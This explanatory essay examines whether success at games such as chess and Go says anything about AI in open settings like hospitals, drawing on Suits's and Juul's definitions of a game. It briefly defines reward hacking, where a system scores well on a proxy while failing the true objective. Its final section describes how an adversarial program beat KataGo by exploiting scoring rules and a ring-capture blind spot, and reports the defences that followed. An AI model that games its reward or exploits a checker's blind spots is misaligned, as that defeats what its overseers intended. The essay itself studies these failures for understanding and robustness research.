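# Games as models for real-world AI deployment, and the limits of game-based objectives

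## How games became the standard test of AI

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have used games as test problems since before the field had a name. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the American mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how a computer might choose its moves. An IBM machine beat the world chess champion in 1997. In 2016 a program from the AI company DeepMind beat one of the world's strongest players of Go, an East Asian board game in which players place stones to surround territory. People often read such victories as evidence of what AI can do in hospitals, courts and other open settings. The strength of that evidence depends on what the games have in common with those settings.

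### The vocabulary, on a three-by-three grid

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is simple enough to illustrate all the terms. Two players take turns marking a three-by-three grid, and the first to get three marks in a row wins. If one player is a program, that program is the *agent*, the part of the set-up that makes choices. The *state* is the current grid, and an *action* is marking an empty square. The *reward* is a number the program receives for what it does, which training pushes it to maximise over time. Here it could be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with nothing until the game ends. A *policy* is a rule that determines which action to take in each state. One simple but poor policy is to take the centre if it is free and otherwise the first empty square.

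*Reinforcement learning* is machine learning in which an agent improves its policy by trial and error, using only rewards, without being shown the right moves. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes an early example, a device made of matchboxes and coloured beads that learned noughts and crosses. According to *Menace*, an article about the machine in the magazine Chalkdust, it had 304 boxes, enough to cover every layout it could meet. Each bead colour stood for a square. The operator found the box for the current layout, drew a bead at random and played the square it indicated. After a loss, the operator removed the beads that had been drawn, and after a win or a draw, the operator added more of the same colours. Good moves became more likely and bad ones disappeared, until the machine was almost perfect. The beads in the boxes are the policy, so anyone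 can inspect it by opening a box and counting them.

Michie's machine needed someone to play against. In *self-play*, a system learns by playing against copies of itself, so it can play as many games as computing time allows, and its opponent improves at the same rate it does.

A parent might want to use the program as a practice partner for a six-year-old. The *true objective* is what the parent wants, which is for the child to enjoy the game and improve at it. The win count is a *proxy objective*, the measurable quantity that training optimises in place of the true one. The two soon conflict, because a perfect player never loses at noughts and crosses, and a child who can never win will lose interest. Researchers speak of reward hacking when a system scores well on the proxy in a way that fails or harms the true objective. *Deployment* is the use of a system on real cases, where its outputs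 affect people. Here it starts when the child sits down to play, and the gap between the win count and the parent's wishes does no harm before then.

### Three meanings of "game"

In everyday speech a game is an activity such as chess, football or hide-and-seek. Ludwig Wittgenstein doubted that these have any one thing in common. The philosopher Bernard Suits answered by defining games as activities whose players willingly accept rules that forbid the easiest means to the goal. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) quotes a more formal definition by the game scholar Jesper Juul. For Juul a game is a rule-based system whose outcomes vary, can be quantified and differ in value. The player makes an effort to influence the outcome and feels attached to it, and the consequences of the activity are "optional and negotiable".

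Game theorists use the word "game" for a model of interacting choices. The founding work is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book. The model needs only players, the strategies open to them (AI researchers call these policies) and what each player gets from each combination of strategies, so it can describe two airlines in a price war. A game is zero-sum, as chess is, if one side's gain is always the other's loss. The theory also assumes that players never make a mistake. Shannon pointed out that two such players would end a game of chess before the first move, either by one resigning or by both agreeing to a draw.

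For an AI researcher, a game is usually a training environment, meaning software that accepts an action and returns a new state and a reward. Schaul and colleagues adapted Juul's definition of a game to this purpose. They objected that a test of machine intelligence should not presuppose a player who exerts effort and makes meaningful choices, so they kept the rules, the numerical outcome and the differing values, and replaced the player with an agent whose actions affect the result. Their objection concerned only the player, but they also dropped Juul's condition that a game's consequences be optional. Someone who loses at a chess club, for example, goes home unharmed. Without that condition, nothing in the definition separates a chess program from a simulated intensive-care ward with a score attached, and it becomes easy to move from "AI is very good at games" to "AI is very good at anything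 one can write down as a game".

### From Shannon to AlphaZero

Shannon conceded that chess was perhaps of no practical importance, but he hoped it would serve as a "wedge" for more significant problems. He gave four reasons for starting there. The moves and the goal are sharply defined. The problem is neither trivial nor too hard to solve satisfactorily. People generally think skilful play requires thought, so a successful machine would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by thinking. Finally, the discrete structure of chess suits a digital computer.

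Perfect play was impractical because Shannon estimated that there were 10<sup>120</sup> possible lines of play from the opening position, and a machine checking one every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to work through them. He proposed instead looking a few moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with a rough formula: 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for weak pawns and mobility. The formula is a proxy for winning, which is tolerable in chess because every game ends in a result that everyone accepts, and a machine whose formula misjudges positions will lose games.

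Shannon listed the weightier problems as possibilities for the immediate future. An engineer can measure success in some of them, such as designing electrical filters and routing telephone calls, but two competent judges may disagree about which translation between languages or orchestration of a melody is better.

The idea got its slogan fifteen years later. According to Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod defended the expensive computer time he was spending on chess by calling the game the *Drosophila* of AI. Geneticists experiment on *Drosophila*, a fruit fly, because it breeds fast and they hope to learn from it about heredity in general. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon put the comparison into print in 1973, and by the end of that decade it was appearing regularly, though Ensmenger notes that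 researchers never worked out its meaning in more than a superficial way. Fruit flies are useful to geneticists not only because they are convenient, but also because heredity works in much the same way in flies as in cattle or people, so results about flies can apply to other species. AI researchers still had to show that results about chess could apply to other kinds of intelligence.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997 by 3½ games to 2½. It ran on 480 custom chess chips and examined 200 million positions a second. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, did not think this opened the way to solving other problems. His *AI as Sport* (1997) compared computer chess to what genetics might have become if geneticists had concentrated since 1910 on breeding racing fruit flies: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." He still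 believed in chess as an experimental subject, and wanted tournaments with severe limits on computing power, so that programmers would have to find better ideas instead of faster chips. Ensmenger judges computer chess research more harshly, concluding that it produced little fundamental theory. Schaul and colleagues answer "well, no" to whether its techniques proved useful for real-world problems, as had been promised.

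Learning systems renewed the promise. An early forerunner was Arthur Samuel's draughts program of the 1950s, which improved by playing against itself. In 1991 and 1992 Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, which had learned backgammon by self-play, faced some of the best players in the world, and its last version lost a 40-game series to a former world champion by a single point. Tesauro suggested robot control and financial trading as further uses. According to *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), he also warned that success there might be limited because, unlike in backgammon, data would be scarce and the system would have no forward model, meaning no way to compute what an action leads to.

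DeepMind's AlphaGo came next. Hassabis (2016), a co-founder of DeepMind, explains in *AlphaGo* that the company trained the program on 30 million moves from human experts until it could predict the human move 57 per cent of the time, and then had its neural networks play thousands of games against each other. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, was trained without any human games.

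DeepMind then generalised the method and presented AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Given only the rules, one algorithm learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by using a neural network to guide a search through possible moves. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) gives the full results. Training took about nine hours for chess, twelve for shogi and thirteen days for Go. In 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, the leading conventional program, AlphaZero won 155 and lost six.

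McCarthy's complaint applies much less to AlphaZero than to Deep Blue. Deep Blue could only play chess, and its builders had coded much of its chess knowledge by hand. AlphaZero used the same learning procedure successfully for chess, shogi and Go.

### Why researchers chose games

Much of the appeal of games to AI researchers is practical. In *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!*, Togelius (2016) describes starting a doctorate with a plan to build robots that would learn from their mistakes. Each attempt at a task might take a few minutes and the robot needed thousands of attempts, so even a simple experiment would run for days. The robot also usually broke down, and its behavior could change as its batteries ran low. Togelius turned to video games instead. Schaul and colleagues mention a version of *Super Mario Bros.* that runs a couple of hundred games a second, and simple board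 games can run at up to millions a second. The software is free or cheap, and a failed attempt costs nothing.

A game also comes with a score, so nobody has to decide what counts as doing well. In chess, for example, the rules define winning. Schaul and colleagues call this a "natural reward function" and list its absence among the drawbacks of robotics and natural language as test problems.

Games also let researchers compare programs with people. Chess players are rated on the Elo scale, where a beginner starts at around 800 and a professional is at around 2400, and programs can be rated on the same scale. Ensmenger points out that other parts of AI had no such measure, so in the lean years of the 1970s chess researchers could show steady progress while language researchers could not. But Canaan and colleagues conclude that no completely fair contest between a person and a machine is possible.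 They describe a program for the video game *Dota 2* that could read the health of every unit in sight at once, while a human has to click on them one by one.

Games became the standard test of AI partly for reasons that had little to do with method. They are fun, the public understands them and there is money in them. The Computer History Museum also traces the pioneers' choice of chess and Go to a philosophical tradition that ranks logic and problem-solving above bodily, emotional and social forms of intelligence, which implied that a machine that mastered chess had mastered the difficult part of intelligence.

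These are good reasons to study AI in games, but weaker reasons to think that games resemble the real world, and several are reasons to think they don't. Plaat (2020) says in *Learning to Play* that clear rules distinguish games from activities like preparing a meal or falling in love, where the goals and rules are often implicit, and that this clarity makes good performance easier to achieve in games.

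### The inference from games to deployment

DeepMind never hid what the games were for. Fortune (2016) quoted Hassabis during the Lee Sedol match as saying that the aim was "not just to beat games", which mattered as a testbed for the company's algorithms. In January of that year Hassabis had already written that, because the methods were general-purpose, he hoped they could one day help with problems "from climate modelling to complex disease analysis". Ten years on he was still calling games "a microcosm of something important in real life", in an interview with Fast Company Middle East (2026). Michie had used the same word in 1963. Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

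1. The system excels at a hard game.
2. The game shares the relevant features of some real task.
3. Therefore the method behind the system will succeed at the real task.

The claim is that the learning method used for Go, applied afresh to a hospital ward, would produce a comparably good system. Nobody proposes using a network trained on Go to run the ward, and Silver and colleagues themselves say that AI systems often fail on even slightly modified versions of a task they have mastered.

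The first premise is secure, because machines now play chess and Go far better than any person, whatever the objections to the fairness of particular contests. The argument therefore depends on the second premise, and especially on the meaning of "relevant". The word has to refer to the features that the method's success depended on. For AlphaZero, these include at least exact rules, an undisputed final score and millions of attempts in which losing did no harm. The conclusion is probably true if the real task shares these features, but if it lacks them, we can infer very little about the task from the victory at Go.

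People tend to assume this premise without noticing. Plaat's explanation is that when a machine does something that only a very clever human could do, we expect it to do as well in other domains, because a clever human would. DeepMind's own researchers are more careful. Moufarek and Bolton (2026) write in *From Atari to EVE Online* that "the real world doesn't come with scores and rule books". The company has responded in part by looking for games that resemble the world more closely, most recently *EVE Online*, a space simulation in which thousands of players run a shared economy. That may well strengthen the second premise for planning over long periods or dealing with many other agents, but it does not help with tasks whose goals people dispute.

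Game research has had successes as well as the disappointments of chess. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, credits AlphaGo's approach with opening the way to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and describes AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements, as the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. Formal proof differs from Go in subject matter, but in both a computer can check each attempt and return a verdict that nobody contests, which is what mattered to the method. Go's roughly 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions made winning at it a great achievement, but a game's difficulty has no bearing on whether the doctors, patients and managers of a hospital agree on what the score should be.

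## What a game is: Suits's definition and its critics

Ludwig Wittgenstein used "game" as his example of a word that people use without trouble but cannot define. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) he asked readers to look at board games, card games and ball games and see whether they all had anything in common. Chess and tennis have winners and losers, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Patience has no opponent. Chess and tennis both take skill, but not the same kind. Wittgenstein found only overlapping similarities, which he called family resemblances. Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, explains the idea with an imaginary family. The mother has curly hair and an underbite, the father has straight hair and buck teeth, and the daughter has curly hair and buck teeth. The parents share none of these features, but each shares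 one with the daughter, which is enough to connect all three.

If games have only this in common, then comparing a hospital ward to a game produces a list of likenesses and differences, with no way to tell which ones matter. Likenesses are also easy to find. Maurice Mandelbaum pointed out in 1965 that telling fortunes with cards looks much like playing patience, yet nobody calls it a game. Yorke adds that Scrabble resembles roof repair, since both use boards. Wittgenstein could reply that people don't call roof repair a game, but then something other than resemblance must guide how they use the word.

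Bernard Suits, a philosopher at the University of Waterloo, thought games could be defined. He published a definition in 1967 and defended it at length in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a comic dialogue led by the grasshopper from Aesop's fable. He wrote there that Wittgenstein's advice to look and see whether games have anything in common was sound, but that Wittgenstein had decided beforehand that games can't be defined and so had seen very little.

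### How Suits built the definition

In *What Is a Game?*, Suits (1967) repeatedly proposes a definition, finds a counterexample, and revises the definition. He starts from the common view that playing is different from working. He treats work as "technical activity", in which someone looks for the most efficient available means to a goal. Game players seem to do the opposite. Runners, for example, go all the way round a track to reach a finish line they could reach sooner by cutting across the infield. So perhaps to play a game is to choose inefficient means on purpose.

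Poker is a problem for this proposal. A poker player wants to end the evening with more money than he had at the start. If another player repays him a hundred-dollar debt at the table, or if he hits someone on the head and takes all their money, he is richer but hasn't won at poker. To win, he must gain money by means that the rules permit, and he will choose the best of those he can find. Poker then looks like technical activity after all, but with restricted means.

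Golf seems to support the proposal only if a golfer simply wants a ball in a hole, since nobody with that aim would walk several hundred yards away and hit it with a stick. A golfer aims to get the ball into the holes in as few strokes as possible, and a stroke is a swing of a golf club, so the aim can't be achieved without swinging a club. Playing sloppily also doesn't make golf more of a game.

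This gives some support to using games as models for work. Within the rules, a good player does what a good worker does, and a program that searches for the strongest legal move is practising something that work also requires. Any difference between games and work must lie in the rules and in why people follow them.

Suits next considers how closely a game's rules are tied to its end. Someone who lies about a golf score may get the trophy but has not won. Outside games, people can usually break a rule and still get what they were after. Suits illustrates this with Professor Snooze, who has fallen asleep under a man-eating shrub on a lawn with a sign reading KEEP OFF THE GRASS. Any sane rescuer would ignore the sign, because saving Snooze and obeying the sign are separate aims, and saving him matters far more. Suits then imagines a rescuer whose single aim is to save Snooze without stepping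 on the grass. This rescuer runs to the athletics building by the permitted paths, signs out a vaulting pole to prod Snooze awake, and returns to find him disappearing into the plant. The rescuer remarks that he didn't win, but at least he played the game.

That sounds like a game, so perhaps a game is any activity in which keeping the rules is part of the end. Suits then changes the story. A Professor Threat is about to murder Snooze. The rescuer has a loaded pistol but believes he must never kill, so he tries to wrestle Threat's weapon away. He arrives too late, and Snooze dies. His aim had the same form as before, to save Snooze without breaking a certain rule, but nobody would call what he did a game.

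Suits argues that how much players care about a game reveals a good deal about them but doesn't affect whether it is a game. One might object that the rule against killing is too serious, and that the rules of a game must always be able to give way to something more important. To test this objection, Suits imagines a racing driver who sees a child crawl onto the track. Swerving off would disqualify him, so he runs the child over. This is monstrous, but he is still racing, and more wholeheartedly than a driver who would have swerved. Suits also describes George, a golfer who has reduced his wife and six children to destitution. His wife complains that golf is no longer a game for him, but the activity that has taken over his life is still golf.

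Since the rules of a game can bind a player absolutely, Suits looks for the limit in the means players allow themselves. A high jumper, for example, refuses to use a ladder. In the last version of the Snooze story, the rescuer has a gun and no objection to killing, but decides for no outside reason to save Snooze by non-lethal means only. Suits counts this as a game, however callous. Good game design depends largely on where the designer draws the line between permitted and forbidden means. If golfers could use a self-guiding ball that went in at every first stroke, golf would be dull. If runners had to stay on the track and the finish line were off it, there would be no race.

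But the rescuer who refused on principle to kill also limited his means, as does a politician who tries to get elected without lying. Their reason for doing so differs from the high jumper's. Suits asks the reader to imagine a labyrinth with paper walls. Someone who wants to get out, but prefers not to damage the walls, will take a lift from a friend in a helicopter. Someone who wants to solve the labyrinth will turn it down, because they accept the walls in order to have something to solve.

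A remaining difficulty is that if players can win only by keeping the rules, the rules cannot exclude more efficient means of winning, because there are none. Suits answers that a game also has a more basic goal than winning. In chess, this goal is an arrangement of pieces that immobilises the opponent's king, which a player could reach by sliding a knight along a diagonal, against the rules. The rules restrict how players may reach this arrangement, and that restriction makes winning possible.

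### The four elements, in chess and Go

Suits (1973) named the parts of the definition in *The Elements of Sport*, taking "lusory" from *ludus*, the Latin word for game. Philosophers still use these names.

The *pre-lusory goal* is a specific, achievable state of affairs that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball in a hole or a boxer on the floor for a count of ten. *Lusory means* are the permitted ways of reaching it. Shooting a boxer would put him on the floor, but it is not a lusory means. *Constitutive rules* are the rules that exclude more efficient means. A golfer who kicks the ball into the hole breaks one and is not playing golf, unlike a golfer who plays badly by ignoring a rule of skill, such as keeping one's eye on the ball. The *lusory attitude* is accepting the constitutive rules only because they make the activity possible. The *lusory goal* is winning,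 which means reaching the pre-lusory goal by lusory means. Suits also defined playing a game more briefly as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", which he admitted was only roughly accurate.

In chess, the pre-lusory goal is an arrangement of pieces in which the enemy king cannot escape, the lusory means are legal moves made in turn, and the constitutive rules exclude shortcuts such as moving twice in a row or taking the king off the board. In Go, the pre-lusory goal is roughly a board on which one's own stones hold more territory than the opponent's. The quickest way to achieve this would be to place fifty stones at once or sweep the opponent's stones off the board, but the rules allow only one stone a turn, and a player may remove enemy stones only by surrounding them completely. Players accept these limits because they make playing Go possible.

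Suits remarks that any achievable state of affairs could become the goal of some game. In his example, Smith wants to travel from A to C to attend a concert, but learns that a rule, and nothing else, prevents him from taking the quickest route, through B. He starts a petition against the rule and is baffled when another traveller, Jones, refuses to sign. Jones has no particular interest in being at C. He wants to get there before Robinson does, without going through B.

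Outside golf, nobody needs a ball to be in a hole. The inventor of a game can therefore choose a goal that is easy to state and check without giving anything up. A hospital, like Smith trying to get to the concert, has a goal that already matters. If its managers replace the recovery of patients with something easier to count, they may lose part of what they wanted. This difference weakens the comparison between games and medicine more than the familiar problem of medicine's complexity does, because a faster computer would not remove it.

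Suits also doubted that skill at a game is much use outside it. He thought people play largely to exercise abilities they have no chance to use in ordinary life, and that a good golf swing is useless for anything but golf. He dismissed the idea that great generals are great chess players as literary mythology, and thought the two skills were no more alike than golf and chopping wood. He offered no evidence for this view, and his definition doesn't imply it, since an activity can put unnecessary obstacles in people's way and still teach them something useful.

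### Rules that have a reason outside the activity

"There's a rule against it" is normally a poor reason for not doing something. Suits calls it the bureaucratic justification, "that is, no justification at all". Outside games, people who give up an efficient means can usually point to some further harm it would do. A country may refrain from using nuclear weapons because of what would follow, and, to use Suits's example, nobody cures a toothache by cutting off their head. In a race, runners stay off the infield because the rules forbid crossing it, even though crossing it would do no further harm.

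Moral rules always have what Suits calls an external reason. People who judge acts by their results follow a moral rule because breaking it would damage some other end. People who think certain duties hold regardless of results follow it because they consider it binding in itself. In both cases, obeying the rule makes an action right, whereas in games, Suits writes, "it makes the action". Technical rules also have an external reason. A writer follows the lines on ruled paper to write straight, and would do without them if the words came out straight anyway.

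Michie's matchbox machine learned noughts and crosses by trying moves at random and losing many games. A doctor who wants to know which of several treatments works best could learn in the same way, by giving patients treatments at random, seeing who died and adjusting. Law and medical ethics forbid this method, though it might well be efficient. The prohibition therefore superficially resembles a constitutive rule, and medicine could seem to be a game with unusually strict rules.

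The helicopter example shows what is wrong with that description. Doctors would accept a simulator accurate enough to find the best treatment without risk to anyone, whereas golfers would turn down the self-guiding ball. The restriction on doctors exists to protect patients, and its details follow from that purpose. Doctors can run randomised trials, but only with the patients' consent and an outside committee's approval, and they may have to stop early if one treatment is plainly worse. If part of the restriction turned out to protect nobody, doctors would have good reason to petition against it, like Smith. Finding that the knight's move protects nobody would give chess players no reason to abolish it.

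In software the difference between the two kinds of rule disappears, because a programmer can enter either kind as an action missing from the list of permitted actions or as a penalty in the reward. This does no harm in the cases the programmer foresaw. In other cases, people use the reason for a rule to work out how it applies. When a dying patient who has run out of treatments asks for an untested drug, doctors and regulators can argue about whom the restriction protects. Courts often interpret legal rules by their purposes too. In chess, nobody needs to know the purpose of the knight's move to apply it, however strange the position.

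### Where the definition strains

Chess is one of the harder cases for Suits's definition. Angela Schneider and Robert Butcher argued in 1997 that the goal of a game sometimes cannot be described without its means. Checkmate is their best example. A king is in checkmate when an enemy piece is attacking it and it has no legal escape, and only the rules of chess determine what counts as attacking or as legal. It is hard to see how one could describe checkmate, unlike golf's ball in a hole, to somebody who has never heard of the game.

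In a 2006 article that Yorke summarises, Suits replied by separating a game of chess from the *institution* of chess. A teacher can set up a checkmate on a board to show a pupil what one looks like without anyone having played a game. The demonstration depends on the institution, meaning the established rules and the general understanding of them, but it doesn't require anyone to have followed those rules to reach the position. Suits denied that the institution was a perfect chess game in a Platonic heaven. He also used the institution to explain how people can fail to play properly. In a passage quoted in Mitchell's *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, triflers recognise the rules but not the goal, cheats recognise the goal but not the rules, and spoilsports recognise neither.

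The reply saves the definition, but only by placing the goal of chess before any particular game rather than before chess itself. Vossen (2008), in *Chess is Not a Game*, uses a related distinction against Suits. She finds a pre-lusory goal in a game of chess but none in the idea of the game, and concludes that chess is not a game. Borge (2025), in *Rethinking the notion of prelusory goal*, would abandon Suits's notion for sport altogether and say that people simply want, beforehand, to take part in a sporting event and enjoy it.

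The critics seem to be right about checkmate, and their point helps explain why chess suited computers so well. The rules define checkmate completely, so a program can recognise it from the board alone. In golf, though, somebody has to see whether the ball has gone in. A patient's recovery is even less like checkmate, because it matters whether or not anybody has written rules about it, and no rule book settles whether it has happened.

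Make-believe raises a different problem for the definition. Suits excludes ring-a-ring-a-roses, one of Wittgenstein's own examples, because the children follow a script, as actors do in a play. Role-playing games have no script and often no winner. Suits discusses them in four chapters of *The Grasshopper*. Tillman (2025), in *Suits on make-believe games*, finds the discussion uncharacteristically unclear, but takes Suits to argue that playing such a game is fundamentally the same as playing any other. If so, a final score is not essential to games, and a researcher who wanted to train a system on make-believe would have to invent a score.

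Games of pure chance are a difficult case for Suits's definition because they involve no skill. Suits says they almost fit it, and mentions Russian roulette and showdown, a form of poker in which players make no decisions. He thinks these games appeal to bored people by giving them hope and fear.

A more basic challenge is that some games may have no rules at all. In *The Rules of the Game*, an extract from *The Grasshopper*, Suits uses a story about two retired generals, Ivan and Abdul, to ask whether two people could play a game without any rules, and argues that it would collapse into chaos. *A critique of Suits's (alleged) counterexample to Wittgenstein's position on the definability of 'game'* (2019) accepts that this may be true of organised, competitive games but offers catch as an exception. A parent whose child keeps hold of the ball says "throw it back" and does not cite a rule,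 and nobody can cheat at catch. One could write rules for it, but they would only describe what the players were already doing. The article also defends Wittgenstein, whom it reads as objecting to the assumption that every definition must state an essence, not to definitions themselves.

The philosopher Thomas Hurka replies to such objections that a few mismatches with ordinary usage do not matter if the definition picks out something unified and important. That seems fair, because Suits's account fits organised, competitive games well, and AI became famous through games of that kind, even if he may not have found what every game has in common.

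### What AI researchers left out

Jesper Juul wanted a definition that would cover video games as well as chess and football. His *The Game, the Player, the World* (2003) compares seven earlier definitions, including Suits's, and keeps most of what they share. It leaves out the requirement that players use less efficient means, which only Suits had included. Juul later objected that a race could allow runners to cut across the infield. Mitchell answers that this would be a shorter race, which would still forbid bicycles and bear traps. That answer works for races that people run. But in a computer game, as Juul notes, the computer enforces the rules, so a chess program connected to ordinary chess software usually has no forbidden shortcut it could take.

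Two of Juul's requirements explain why games and computers suit each other so well. The rules must be clear enough that players don't have to argue about them every time they play, and the outcome must be indisputable. The goal of *Pac-Man*, for example, is to score points, not to "move in a pretty way". Games that people pass on informally tend to become clearer in this way, because play stops whenever the players disagree. As a result, games that are thousands of years old turned out to be easy to program.

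Juul's last requirement is that the consequences be optional and negotiable. He tests it on traffic, which has rules, better and worse outcomes, and drivers who make an effort and care whether they arrive. Traffic is not a game, because a crash has consequences whether or not anyone agreed to them. Professional football meets the requirement even though careers depend on the results, because other people can play by the same rules with nothing at stake. Suits has no such requirement, so George is still playing golf even though his family suffers real consequences.

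A hospital ward fails Juul's test just as traffic does. A simulated ward might pass, but Juul's distinction between implementations and adaptations limits what that would achieve. Chess on a computer is an *implementation* because every position in the software corresponds exactly to a position on a wooden board, while football on a computer is an *adaptation* because the software simplifies the physics and leaves out the players' bodies. When AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, it learned the same chess that people play. A system that learns on a simulated ward is learning an adaptation, and anything the simulation leaves out can hurt a patient later.

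Juul's definition of a game includes the player's attachment to the outcome: winning makes people happy and losing makes them unhappy. He linked this attachment to Suits's lusory attitude, as part of a contract that players accept when they begin. Schaul and colleagues replaced the player with an agent and dropped the attachment, arguing that a test can assess only what an agent does, not inner processes such as awareness. Their definition therefore leaves open whether a program that wins is playing in Suits's sense.

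| | Suits | Juul | Schaul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Required | Required | Required |
| Something to aim at | A state of affairs | Outcomes of differing value | Outcomes of differing value |
| Quantifiable outcome | Not required | Required | Required |
| Rules that exclude more efficient means | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Player's attitude | Accepts the rules for the sake of the activity | Makes an effort and cares about the outcome | None |
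| Optional consequences | Not required | Required | Not required |

All three definitions include rules and something to aim at, and assume that somebody or something acts. Only the philosophical definition requires that the rules exclude better means and that people accept them for the sake of the activity. Suits needed those features to tell games from work, and the engineers' definition, which lacks them, covers both. That breadth is an advantage in a test of general intelligence. But calling a medical treatment a game in the engineers' sense means only that someone has written down rules, possible actions and a way of scoring the results. The score may leave out something the patients want.

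## Whether a program that wins is playing the game

AlphaZero could not cheat at chess, because the software around it offered only legal moves, and it could not decline the game. For Suits, players have to accept the rules for the sake of the activity. On a strict reading of this requirement, a program that can neither accept nor refuse the rules, such as AlphaZero, is not playing chess and only carries out a strategy in a game that other people have set up.

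To show that AlphaZero isn't playing the game, the argument needs the stronger claim that AlphaZero has no attitude to the rules at all, not just that it can't break them. People who play chess online can't make illegal moves either, because the website rejects them, but they are still playing. They know the rules and chose to play under them, and most would be annoyed if the website allowed an illegal move.

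### The card, the dealer and the casino

In a 2024 essay, the game designer Frank Lantz reached a similar conclusion without using Suits's definition. He starts with Bowser, the villain of *Super Mario Bros.* Nobody thinks Bowser is playing, because he is part of the game, like the net in tennis. Yet people readily say that the computer opponent in the strategy game *StarCraft II* is playing. Lantz asks whether the same code would be playing if it also controlled a villain in the game's story missions. It would be odd if the answer depended on which mode the human had chosen.

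Lantz's main examples come from blackjack, in which each player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. A person who follows a printed card listing the best action for every hand is playing blackjack, but the card itself isn't. Lantz thinks the dealer isn't playing either, even though she holds cards and draws more, because the casino's rules fix everything she does. If she drew another card on 17, the players could stop the game and demand a correction, just as tennis players would if the wind blew down the net.

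The casino does seem to be playing, because the company chooses to offer blackjack and can stop. It sets the stakes and the number of decks, sees how much it is winning or losing, and can change its approach. The card responds differently to a 6 and a 7, but it has no means of distinguishing blackjack from gin rummy. Lantz groups AlphaGo with the card, as "a very complex strategy". Such strategies, called policies in reinforcement learning, don't play games.

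Lantz requires less of a player than Suits does. He counts even a small child who barely understands the rules and a dog playing fetch as players, though neither fully accepts rules for the sake of the activity. For him, a player must be able to tell the game apart from its surroundings, notice how it is going, care about the result and decide to do something different. An observer can look for all of these in behaviour except caring about the result.

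### Performance as the only measure

A friend of Lantz's, also a game designer, replied that this was like denying that aeroplanes fly because they don't flap their wings. The friend considered Deep Blue a brilliant chess player, "full stop", because we have only one way to measure how brilliant a chess player is.

For many purposes the friend is right. A grandmaster who wants to know whether a sacrifice works should use a chess program, and the answer is equally useful whether or not the program is really playing. If the disagreement were only about the word "playing", people could use it as they liked.

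But Lantz concludes that a system stuck inside a game can lose in the same silly way again and again, because nothing in it registers that it is losing. This is a claim about performance, so his friend should be willing to test it too. The dispute also affects what we can infer from a record of victories. If the software enforced the rules in every game, the record is no evidence of whether the system would follow them when it could break them.

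### How a weak strategy beats KataGo

KataGo is a free Go program that learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and is far stronger than the best human players. Before each move it searches ahead, and its users measure the search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, which did not learn from these games. The adversary could consult KataGo's network to predict its replies but had no access to its inner workings, and on the board it could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It began with random moves against early, weak versions of KataGo and faced stronger ones as it improved.

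The first adversary exploited the scoring. In a typical game it held one corner and had a few stray stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. Human players would normally agree that those stones were lost and award the area to KataGo. KataGo used computer Go rules that do not allow such agreements, so the stray stones kept the area from counting as its territory. KataGo passed too early, the adversary also passed, and the game ended with the adversary ahead. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

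They then trained a new adversary against the corrected KataGo, using about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. It won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against the original program at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than any human. At ten million visits, when one move can take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

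*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, explains the trick. A Go player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary builds a group, KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones, and the adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to rescue the ring but doesn't take them. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often changes its estimate only one move before it loses the ring.

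The adversary is otherwise terrible at Go, and amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, learned the trick by studying its games and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, with no help from a computer. Pelrine won even after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, and a human professional with that advantage would practically never lose. Others have since used the trick against several more Go programs.

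Beating KataGo by playing good Go is much harder. According to 凤凰网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. Shin had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. In the deciding game, Shin avoided fights and secured territory. Although the two versions of KataGo were years apart, the difference in handicap is still large, since Shin received two stones while Pelrine gave KataGo nine.

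### Attempts to repair it

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested a cause in a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, an article about the attack. He thought the network probably judges a group's safety by passing information about nearby empty points from stone to stone. This simple method would work in more than 99.9 per cent of positions, so training would do little to produce a better one. Wu was more than 70 per cent confident that something like this was happening.

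From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its self-play games from positions in which the trick was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. In the first, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the second, the researchers built a new Go program around a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, to test whether KataGo's older type of network caused the weakness.

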